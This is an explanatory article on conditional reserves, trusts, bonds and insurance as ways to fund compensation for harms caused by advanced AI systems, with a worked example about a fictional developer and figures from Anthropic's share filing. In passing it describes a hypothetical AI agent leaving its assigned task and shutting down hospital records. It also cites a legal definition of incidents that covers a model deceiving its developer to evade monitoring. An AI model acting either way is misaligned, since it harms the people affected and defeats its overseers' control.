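# Conditional reserves and liability set-asides for losses from advanced AI systems

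## What is a conditional reserve, and how does it differ from insurance or capital?

A conditional reserve is money that a company must set aside and cannot freely use once the company, one of its products or an event meets a condition that a rule defines in advance. The money is reserved for one purpose, usually paying people harmed by the company's activity. Such rules are familiar in industries where a single firm can leave behind costs that exceed its own worth. In the United States, the owner of a hazardous waste site must show, while still in business, that money is available to close the site safely and to compensate neighbours after an accidental release. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, the requirement is meant to place those costs on owners rather than taxpayers.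 Such proof is called *financial assurance*, whether it takes the form of cash, a bank's promise or an insurance policy.

Some writers want a similar arrangement for companies that build advanced AI, meaning the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model might help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, or cause harm without being told to while carrying out a task, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. So far the reserve is only a proposal. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but those laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

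### One reserve from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, a rule requires developers such as the fictional Halden to hold a reserve for any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without step-by-step human help. The rule sets the reserve once, at 10% of the revenue the developer expects from the model in its first year on sale. It exempts models that a developer is still testing in-house.

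Halden owes nothing while it is only testing its new model. Before the launch, an outside evaluator tests whether the model can break into a practice network. It succeeds, and the regulator places the model in the class. Halden expects $2 billion of revenue in the first year, so the reserve is $200 million. The company pays this into a trust account at a bank in four instalments of $50 million, one at the start of each quarter. The bank, as trustee, then controls the money, and Halden cannot spend it on chips or salaries.

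In August a customer's agent (a copy of the model that works through a task on its own) departs from its assigned task and shuts down a hospital group's records system. The hospitals and their patients establish claims of $90 million. The trust holds $150 million from three instalments, so the trustee pays the claims in full and has $60 million left. Halden's October instalment brings the balance to $110 million. Two years later the company withdraws the model. The rule keeps the account open for another three years in case of late claims. None arrive, and the regulator allows Halden to recover the $110 million with interest.

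The result would be worse if the accident happened in February, when the trust would hold only one instalment of $50 million and the victims would have to pursue Halden itself for the other $40 million. Real trusts can also be funded in instalments. EPA's *RCRA Financial Assurance*, a set of training slides on the waste rules, describes a "pay-in period" over which an owner fills a trust in increments. That makes sense for a landfill, because the owner knows roughly when it will close. But nobody knows when an accident will happen, and a reserve that fills slowly holds the least in a model's first months on the market, when its developer has the least experience of how customers use it.

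### The six parts of a scheme

Anyone drafting such a rule must define six things. The *trigger* is the test that activates the requirement, in Halden's case the ability to break into defended networks. The *base* is the amount from which the regulator calculates the reserve, and the *rate* is the percentage applied to it (10% of $2 billion). *Custody* covers who holds the money and who can order it paid out. The *release rule* sets when claimants are paid and when the company gets back what is left. The *exemption* excludes certain firms, products or activities, for a limited time or below a certain size; Halden's in-house testing was exempt.

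The American waste rules show how these parts work in practice. For closing a site, the base is an estimate of what an outside contractor would charge, the rate is in effect 100%, and the owner must adjust the figure for inflation every year. For accidents, EPA sets fixed minimums instead of using an estimate. Every owner must have cover of at least $1 million per sudden accident, such as a fire or explosion, and $2 million a year in total. Owners of landfills and similar land-based units must add $3 million per slow leak and $6 million a year. A reserve for AI would be almost entirely for accidents, which nobody can quote for in advance the way a contractor can quote for capping a landfill.

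Under the 2008 text of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, the regulator agrees to end a closure trust when the owner substitutes another approved form of assurance or no longer has to maintain any. An official who refuses to reimburse an owner from the trust must give detailed reasons in writing. An owner who will remove all the waste from a tank does not need assurance for that tank's long-term care after closure.

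### Who would pay, and what would set it off

AI proposals usually target the *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers tend to use computing power instead. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models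 whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million. It would also cover those whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, even if they have no products on sale yet.

A *capability threshold* is a defined level of dangerous ability in a model. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks applies to a model that can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws (reproduced in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). At present, crossing such a threshold triggers safeguards under the company's own policy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as an "if-then commitment". Under a conditional reserve, crossing the threshold would also trigger a payment.

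An *incident threshold* is a defined amount of harm, or a defined kind of safety failure, that counts as a trigger. The closest legal equivalent is SB 53's "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers some cases without a victim, such as when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days but does not have to set aside a reserve because of it.

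The choice between a capability threshold and an incident threshold determines whom the money can help. A capability threshold triggers collection before anyone is hurt. An incident threshold set at actual harm triggers it only after the first accident, so the fund can help only later victims unless the rule lets the first victims claim on it.

### The neighbouring instruments

The word "reserve" is confusing because accountants, bankers and insurers use it for different things. An accounting *provision* is an entry in the books. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* defines it as "a liability of uncertain timing or amount", which a company records once it will probably have to pay. Recording a provision moves no cash. After the hospital accident, Halden could have shown a provision of $90 million even with an empty bank account. When it first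 paid into the trust, it would have had no provision to show, because nothing had yet gone wrong.

*Capital* is the owners' stake in a company, made up of what they paid for their shares plus the profits the company has kept. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against saying that a bank "holds" or "sets aside" capital, because capital is a source of funding, not an asset. Capital absorbs losses of every kind, but the company may already have spent the money. An AI developer can have billions in capital while its assets are mostly computer chips rather than cash.

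Their primer also distinguishes a bank's expected losses from its unexpected losses. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default can cover those losses by charging slightly more than 5% interest. Capital absorbs the extra losses in a year when twenty default. AI developers have no comparable record from which to estimate their expected losses. Insurers also lack reliable data, which EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) gives as one reason they hesitate to cover large AI losses.

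With *insurance*, the company pays a premium and the insurer pays victims out of its own money, up to the policy limit. Victims may go unpaid if the policy ends or the insurer fails. Insurers that cover the closure of American waste sites may cancel only if the owner stops paying premiums, but a company nearing bankruptcy may well do that. EPA's *Research and Analysis in Support of UIC Class VI Program Financial Responsibility* (2010) records that one participant in discussions held in 2009 was worried about insurers failing. Those discussions concerned wells for storing carbon dioxide underground, which, like advanced AI, have a short loss record and could lead to claims many years later.

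With a *surety bond* or a *letter of credit*, another firm (a surety or a bank, respectively) promises to pay if the company does not. Unlike an insurer, this guarantor expects the company to repay it, so it has reason to examine the company's finances closely before signing. The waste rules include two kinds of surety bond. Under a payment bond the surety pays money, and under a performance bond it may do the clean-up itself instead. Only the payment bond is easy to apply to AI, because a surety can hire someone to cap a landfill but cannot undo the theft of medical records.

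A *trust* or *escrow* account is cash held by a third party. A trustee holds it for named people or purposes, while an escrow agent holds it until stated conditions are met. Halden's reserve was a trust, the purest form of conditional reserve. A regulator can also accept a bond, a letter of credit or an insurance policy instead of cash, as EPA does. The company can then keep more of its money in use, but claimants depend on the guarantor to pay.

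Some regulators accept a *self-bond*, which is a company's promise to pay, backed by its own finances and no outside security. American law allows this for some coal mines, though people consulted for the Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) thought it had become riskier after a run of bankruptcies in the industry. EPA's financial test for waste sites also relies on the company's own finances. One way to pass is to have an investment-grade credit rating, most assets in the United States, and tangible net worth of more than $10 million and at least six times the estimated costs. One participant in the carbon-storage discussions called self-insurance "great while the companies are making money". Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" with investors' funds, according to EconoFact, but such a fund becomes a conditional reserve only when a rule sets the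 amount and prevents the company from accessing it.

The remaining two instruments spread the cost over an industry. In a *levy-funded pool*, every member pays a regular charge, and the pool pays when a member cannot. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, for example, uses a small tax on each ton of coal to support disabled miners whose employers have closed or gone bankrupt. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes an AI version, funded at least partly by the industry, for victims who could not win in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm. With a *retrospective premium*, members owe contributions only after one of them has had an accident.

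These instruments differ most when the company goes bankrupt, which may happen because of the same accident that creates the claims. The table shows what usually happens in bankruptcy, though local insolvency law or the wording of a policy or trust deed can change this.

| Instrument | Whose money reaches the victims | When that money goes in | Does it survive the company's bankruptcy? |
|---|---|---|---|
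| Accounting provision | The company's, if it has any left | Never; it is a book entry | No |
| Capital | The owners' | When investors buy shares or the company retains profits | No; losses have usually consumed it |
| Self-bond or financial test | The company's | When the bill arrives | No |
| Insurance | The insurer's | Premiums before a loss, payout after it | Yes, if the policy is in force and the insurer solvent |
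| Surety bond or letter of credit | The guarantor's, which then seeks repayment from the company | After the company fails to pay | Yes, if the guarantor is solvent |
| Trust or escrow | The company's, in a third party's hands | Beforehand, at once or in instalments | Generally yes, up to the sum already paid in |
| Levy-funded pool | The industry's | Continuously, beforehand | Yes, while the pool has money |
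| Retrospective premium | The other members' | After an accident | Yes, except for the failed firm's own share |

### What a reserve cannot do

A reserve pays for harm but does not itself prevent it. Halden's $150 million did not keep the agent out of the hospital's systems, and whether the prospect of tying up such a sum makes a developer more careful is a separate question about incentives. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards, and that no one could pay for a catastrophe on the largest scale. It calls for licensing, testing before release and legal power to halt a dangerous activity, though it also asks for financial backstops.

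A reserve can be too small even for losses far short of extinction. OpenAI ties its capability thresholds to the risk of "severe harm", which, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Halden's reserve, fully paid in, would cover 0.1 per cent of a $200 billion loss.

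## Why require money before any harm has happened, and what does it cost?

The main economic reason for requiring money in advance is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the damages a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company would lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk to everyone else, and then spend too little on safety.

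### How limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

In Shavell's model a company chooses its level of precaution, x, measured by what the precaution costs. More precaution lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm H, and the company has assets A. If the law makes the company pay for any harm it causes, even without fault (a rule called *strict liability*), its owners choose x to make this sum as small as possible:

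x + p(x) · min(A, H)

The term min(A, H) is the smaller of the company's assets and the harm. The cost to society is x + p(x) · H, because somebody bears the full harm whether or not the company can pay. A company whose assets exceed the harm faces the same cost, but one with fewer assets ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion of assets has a model with a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. A precaution costing $60 million a year, such as round-the-clock monitoring of the model, would cut that chance to 1%. This would reduce society's expected losses by $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion), which is more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so it would save only $20 million a year in expected losses and would turn the precaution down. It would need $6 billion at stake to break even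 on the precaution.

The model treats precaution as effort rather than cash. Cash spent on monitoring costs the owners slightly less than the amount spent, because the developer would lose that money anyway if an accident happened. Accidents are so rare here that this reduces the $60 million cost by only about $0.6 million.

The gap is narrower under *negligence*, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law expects. If a court would accept the monitoring as proper care, a developer that buys it is not liable. That saves the developer 2% of its assets rather than 1%, so it needs only $3 billion at stake for the monitoring to be worth buying. But courts have to know what proper care is, which will be much easier for a lorry's brakes than for a model that its own developer does not fully understand.

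### Moving money is different from adding it

Suppose a regulator now orders the developer to put its entire $2 billion into a trust for accident victims. This does not make the developer more careful. An accident would still cost the owners $2 billion and monitoring would still save them only $20 million, so they would still decline to monitor. The trust does change who gets the money after an accident, because other creditors can no longer reach it.

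The rule gives the owners more to lose only if it sets aside money that they would otherwise have kept after an accident. If they must add $4 billion of their own, the developer has $6 billion at stake and the monitoring breaks even. The effect is the same if the developer already has $6 billion and the trust blocks a planned $4 billion payment to shareholders.

Suppose the developer owes a bank $1.5 billion and the bank has first claim on its assets. After an accident, the bank would take its $1.5 billion and the victims would share the remaining $500 million. If a trust puts the victims first, the bank bears most of the loss, so it has a reason to insist on monitoring before it lends. But it may charge more interest instead. Drawing on work by the economist Rohan Pitchford, Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that higher charges leave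 the owners with less to lose and can make them less careful.

Shavell's 2005 article is mainly about a blunter rule, which bars people from a dangerous activity unless they have a minimum level of assets. In one of his examples, an accident does harm of 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. People with assets of 50 take the precaution because it saves them 2.5 in expected losses. People with assets of 20 don't, because it would save them only 1. A minimum of 50 makes nobody more careful, but it excludes the people with 20 and leaves those who were already taking the precaution.

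The best minimum asset requirement in this model is always lower than the harm. Someone whose assets fall just short of the harm has nearly the right incentives, so excluding them prevents little damage, and some of the people excluded would have done more good than harm. In 1986 Shavell called such rules "undiscriminating" for this reason. An accident at a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but accidents are rare, so the expected losses might be only $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily have paid the $100,000.

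Companies, unlike the individuals in Shavell's model, can meet a minimum asset requirement by raising money. In Pitchford's model, owners respond to the requirement by investing more, and the company becomes more careful because it has more to lose. Pitchford's model seems to describe AI developers with ready access to investors better than Shavell's does. A small laboratory that investors do not know is more likely to be excluded from the activity, as in Shavell's model, than to raise the money.

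Evidence from the United States is more encouraging than the theory alone would suggest. James Boyd reviewed the country's assurance rules for polluters and concluded that they had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery, though he thought they could be better designed. This is consistent with the theory if many of those polluters would otherwise have kept their money out of reach and abandoned their sites.

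The case for requiring money in advance also depends on who the victims are. Shavell argues that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good when a company mainly endangers its own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product. Hospitals that buy an AI agent can bargain over its safety this way, but their patients can't, and neither can people whose bank is attacked with the help of a model the bank never bought.

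### What about a developer worth a trillion dollars?

Small developers are more obviously at risk of being judgment-proof than the largest ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic was less certain because investors might rescue them. OpenAI's valuation has since risen sharply. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports", reported that it was seeking funding at more than four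 times that figure.

A developer that investors value at $1 trillion is not judgment-proof against a $10 billion accident. Its owners would bear the whole loss, so the monitoring would save them the full $100 million a year and they would buy it.

If an accident caused $200 billion in harm, which is within OpenAI's own definition of "severe harm", the company might be unable to pay even with a valuation of $1 trillion. That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn from future models, and an accident of that size could lead governments to ban those models. If the valuation fell to $100 billion, the company could not raise $200 billion by selling shares, and victims would not be fully compensated. The owners would already have a very strong reason to prevent the accident, since they would lose $900 billion. In this case, a reserve would help the victims without doing much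 for safety.

A $5 trillion catastrophe would exceed even the developer's full valuation, and no plausible reserve would cover the difference. The developer would therefore take only a fifth of the harm into account, like the $2 billion company facing a $10 billion accident.

Companies can also sometimes shield assets from liability, as Shavell points out. An obvious way for a large developer to do this is to run its riskiest model through a subsidiary that owns very little. A reserve held by the subsidiary, or a guarantee from its parent, would put at stake some of the money that the corporate structure had protected. This may be the strongest argument for requiring a reserve from a rich company.

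### Bonds for risks that nobody can measure

The calculations above assume that the probability of an accident is known. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes an *assurance bond* for activities where it is unknown. A company would deposit money in an interest-bearing escrow account, equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The company would get the deposit back only if it could prove that the damage had not happened or would not happen.

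Costanza and Cornwell argue in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (1992) that such a bond suits new technology. Nobody knows how likely a newly synthesised chemical is to cause harm, and the public bears the consequences. The bond transfers the cost to the company, which can recover its money sooner by paying for research or switching to a safer process. The company would receive partial refunds as the evidence improved, and a quasi-judicial body would settle disputes. Perrings argues in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that if an activity has no precedent, experiments before its introduction are the only source of information about its effects.

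This reasoning suits a new AI model quite well, since testing is the only way its developer can learn about it before release. The refund rule suits it much less well. A chemical company can sample the groundwater around its plant, but an AI developer cannot prove that no user will ever get its model to help with a cyberattack. Strictly requiring proof would therefore lock up the money for as long as anyone could use the model.

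The size of the bond is an even bigger difficulty. The requirement Shavell considers best is smaller than the harm, because a larger one would prevent useful activity. Costanza and Perrings want the bond to cover the worst case, which some researchers think is human extinction for AI. A bond that large would amount to a ban. A ban may be the right policy for some models, but a legislature that wants one should enact it openly.

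*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) compares environmental bonds with bonds in labour economics that workers post and forfeit if they shirk. It focuses on three weaknesses: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Moral hazard arises when someone can gain from bad behaviour at another's expense, and it can affect whoever holds the bond. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds profits from falsely accusing an honest worker of shirking. A regulator that could add forfeited AI reserves to its own budget would face a similar temptation, which is a good reason to have an independent trustee hold them.

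A company faces a *liquidity constraint* when it cannot raise the cash for a bond even though its project is worthwhile. The law also restricts what a bond may demand. For instance, courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the actual loss, though a statute could avoid that obstacle.

Shogren and colleagues used farm pollution as their main example. Fertiliser from many fields drains into the same river, so it is hard to show whose bond should cover the damage. AI could raise the same difficulty if criminals used several companies' models in one attack.

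### What $10 billion in trust would cost

Suppose a developer must keep $10 billion in trust. The trustee buys government bonds that pay 4% a year, while the developer's investors require a 12% return. The difference of 8 percentage points, or $800 million a year, is the *carrying cost* of the reserve. Costanza and Cornwell define the cost of a bond in the same way but expect it to be minimal on average. That is too optimistic for a company whose investors expect such high returns.

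Still, $800 million is probably an overestimate. Investors require 12% because AI companies are risky, so they should accept a lower return on the part of the company that consists of safe government bonds. The economy does not lose the use of the money either, since the government spends what it borrows. The full $800 million is realistic if the developer cannot raise more money and has to abandon a project that would have earned 12%.

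Even half that amount is large compared with the benefit in the earlier example, where monitoring costs $60 million and avoids $100 million of expected losses, for a net gain of $40 million a year. Imposing a carrying cost of $400 million to obtain that gain would make no sense. To be worthwhile, a reserve of this size would have to lead to many such precautions or be valuable as a way to compensate victims. If a regulator already knows that monitoring works, ordering the developer to install it is far cheaper. But as Shavell points out, safety rules are limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that follows them does not pay for the harm it still causes.

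A guarantee would need less cash. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee for a surety bond at 1% to 5% of its amount, or $100 million to $500 million on a $10 billion bond. That range is for the kind of bonds building contractors buy, which sureties can price because they have seen many contractors fail. Sureties would probably charge an AI developer more, if they agreed to cover it at all.

A developer might fund a reserve by cutting safety work, which brings in no revenue. This is a real danger for a company short of cash, but a formula that lowers the reserve when a developer adds safeguards can reverse the incentive, which a flat reserve cannot do. If installing the monitoring reduced the required reserve by $1 billion, the developer would save $80 million a year in carrying costs. It would then buy the monitoring for $60 million, even though it had refused to do so for fear of liability.

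A reserve may also protect incumbents. Costanza and Cornwell accept that their bond would favour large businesses and call this "exactly the desired effect", because a company that cannot cover the damage it might do should not pass the cost to the public. They suggest that small firms could form associations to share the burden or move to safer activities. This is a fair answer for a small company with a dangerous model, since the company's size does not make the model safer. But it is incomplete, because a bond could also exclude a company that can pay for all the harm it is expected to cause but cannot deposit enough to cover the worst case, as in Shavell's example of a chemical plant. In AI, the excluded companies would include some of the few potential competitors to the largest developers.

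The remaining worry is that developers would move abroad. A rule that applied to companies training models in a country would encourage this. It would be much harder to escape a rule that applied to sales there, because the developer would have to give up its customers in the country. A locally held reserve is especially useful against a foreign developer, whose other assets may be beyond the reach of local courts. A sales-based rule is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer may have no local sales to lose and the model could still harm people in the country.

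### Could insurers make developers more careful?

An insurer could have both a financial reason to inspect the developer and the power to raise its costs, but nobody involved in a reserve has both. Shavell shows that insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Someone with $100,000 of assets and no insurance gains an expected $100 by lowering the probability of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover, the same improvement could reduce the premium by $500.

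If the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is, insurance weakens the customer's incentive to take care, because the customer pays the same premium however it behaves and has less of its own money at stake. Shavell's electricity company, once insured for $1 billion, might stop paying for better operator training if the insurer could not tell how well the operators were trained. A reserve of the developer's own money avoids this problem. Whether insurance or a reserve does more for safety therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can judge an AI developer's precautions.

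Trout is fairly hopeful that insurers can reduce harm from AI, though he works for an AI insurance company (which did not pay for the research). He argues that they do so when something is making companies less careful than they should be and insurers are able to correct it. He finds several such causes among frontier developers: they are racing for market share, their safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and their founders tend to be overconfident. He considers these more important than judgment-proofness. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes only, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

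Trout would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with a *pure captive*, an insurer that the developer alone owns and that insures nobody else. A plain reserve has the same weakness as a captive because no independent party examines the risk. A reserve also does little about the race for market share, except by making it more expensive to take part.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, is more sceptical. It draws on cybersecurity, where liability and insurance were supposed to make companies protect their data better. Critics of such schemes, as Trout summarises them, point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, reduced safety to box-ticking or even encouraged customers to hide information. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff described how lawyers brought in after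 a data breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the victims obtain the report, so other companies learn nothing from the breach.

Much the same could happen with AI. A developer that expects to lose $10 billion if its model is found to have caused an accident has a strong incentive to keep the logs from victims. A reserve makes payment more certain once a claimant has proved a case, but it doesn't help the claimant get the evidence. It would need to come with reporting duties and direct safety rules. Safety rules are also better suited than a reserve to precautions that a regulator already understands.

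### Harms that no sum can compensate

Money paid after human extinction would be useless. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, addressed this problem in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). He argued that even people who distrust regulation should want AI companies to buy insurance against ending the world, at premiums that make reckless behaviour unaffordable. He did not expect any government to require such insurance.

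The premiums would be enormous. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, at $1 million per life, is an expected loss of $800 billion. The probability and the value per life are both open to dispute, but any similar figures would produce a premium high enough to stop most projects, which is the purpose of the proposal. A refundable reserve would be a much weaker deterrent, because nobody would be left to claim it after an extinction, and a developer whose project didn't cause one would get the deposit back and lose only the carrying cost. Trout suggests that governments could charge premiums for disasters too large for commercial insurers. For extinction, he says, the charge would be a tax on endangering others, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety.

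In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's own loss, after a near miss. A near miss is an accident that did limited harm but revealed a risk of something far worse. The award would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect damages after the catastrophe. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, and courts award $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected penalty is also $100 million. The developer then has a reason to take the catastrophe into account.

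But the developer must be able to pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets would expect to lose only $20 million, so Weil's proposal has the same judgment-proof problem as ordinary liability. A reserve of new money would help to solve it. American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times that amount.

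Juries would also have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event without reliable data. And the method works only for dangers that tend to produce smaller accidents first. A developer whose model will probably either work well or fail catastrophically, with little in between, would expect to pay almost nothing in punitive damages.

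## What money stands behind AI developers today, and does any law require it?

American companies already have to record some losses before they pay them. The rule, ASC 450, is part of the accounting standards that nearly every large American company follows. It covers a *loss contingency*, a possible loss from something that has already happened, such as a lawsuit over a past act. If the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company must *accrue* it by recording a liability and subtracting the amount from profit at once. If the loss is only reasonably possible (more than remote but less than likely), the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and either estimates the amount or says that it cannot.

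Accruals can be far below what a company eventually pays. If its lawyers expect to lose a case and consider every sum from $100 million to $2 billion equally likely, the company accrues $100 million and discloses that the loss could be larger.

Anthropic's copyright cases show how the rule works. A group of authors sued the company over its alleged use of pirated books to train its models, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion plus interest. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, it paid $300 million of this in 2025 and had recorded the other $1.2 billion as a current liability by 30 June 2026. By then the loss was practically certain and the amount was known. Anthropic also faces suits from music publishers, Canadian authors and news organisations. The music publishers' suits are at an early stage and don't specify damages.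 Anthropic describes the open cases to investors but gives no total for what they might cost.

A company never accrues a loss for a catastrophe that has not happened, however likely it is. Suppose Halden's managers believe that its model has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion accident next year. The expected loss is $500 million, but Halden records nothing because the loss does not arise from a past event. After the accident it might have to record the whole $10 billion, and by then it could be insolvent. Halden would also record nothing for a near miss that gave nobody a claim.

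The standard also forbids companies to accrue for general business risks, because vague reserves let managers hide profits in good years and bring them back in bad ones. A law on conditional reserves would therefore have to make developers move actual cash or obtain a guarantee, whatever their accounts showed, rather than simply tell them to accrue more.

### What Anthropic has, and what it has promised to others

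A company must file a registration statement describing its finances and risks before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore an unusually detailed source on a frontier developer's ability to pay. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. Some of this money may go to existing shareholders, because the registration statement also provided for them to sell some of their own shares.

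Even before the sale, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about 88 times the book settlement. It could therefore easily pay a claim as large as any it has settled so far. If investors still valued the company at more than $1 trillion after an accident, it could also raise much more by selling new shares.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, which is more than half of its cash. It expects to pay the rest largely from future revenue or fundraising. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million. An accident that drove customers away would reduce its revenue, but the company would still be bound by these contracts.

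This matters to victims because, in an American bankruptcy, suppliers with unpaid contracts and people with accident claims generally share whatever is left after secured lenders are paid. Suppose a developer fails with $100 billion of assets, victims are owed $60 billion, and suppliers prove claims of $240 billion. Everyone receives a third of what they are owed, so the victims get $20 billion. If the developer had already put $60 billion in trust for accident victims, they would get the full amount and the suppliers would share the remaining $40 billion.

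A reserve might cost Anthropic little today. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand. Holding cash in a trust adds almost no cost if the company would otherwise keep it in safe investments. The cost rises when the company needs that cash to pay for its computers, and it will need much of it soon.

### How much insurance can a developer buy?

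Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know for certain how much insurance the company has. In October 2025 Bipasha Dey summarised a Financial Times report for Reuters. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the newspaper that it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but another person said the figure was significantly lower. They all agreed that the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. Cover of $300 million would have paid for a fifth of Anthropic's book settlement.

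OpenAI had also discussed setting money aside in a captive insurer. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a repost of the Financial Times story. OpenAI told the newspaper it had insurance but did not currently have a captive, and declined to comment on its plans.

A captive insurer at least keeps the money in a separate company, but if a large claim exceeds its funds, the parent must pay the rest.

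Anthropic has already had to use its own money because its insurance did not fully pay for the book settlement. Sellers (2026) reports this in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, citing the registration statement. Anthropic has also given *uncapped indemnities*, promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit, which could also draw on the same cash.

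The policies on sale are small compared with what the largest developers could owe. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Insurers often split a large policy into layers and each cover one, so a single customer could buy more than $50 million. But it would take 30 layers of that size to reach the $1.5 billion that Anthropic owed the authors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest developers are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

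Nobody appears to be offering anything close to the $20 billion that Trout took as the upper limit of commercial cover.

Insurers that specialise in AI told the newspaper that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers gain from making the danger sound large, and it is hard to know how they would calculate such a figure with so few past losses. The shortage of cover is better supported, because Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, also said that insurers lacked enough capacity for model developers, even though a broker would like to have more cover to sell.

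Anthropic also warns in its registration statement that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review). It adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

This warning is consistent with what brokers and insurers say, and with Anthropic's experience of the book settlement. On its own, it would be weak evidence, because companies going public commonly list many risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on such offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They have good reason to, since investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out.

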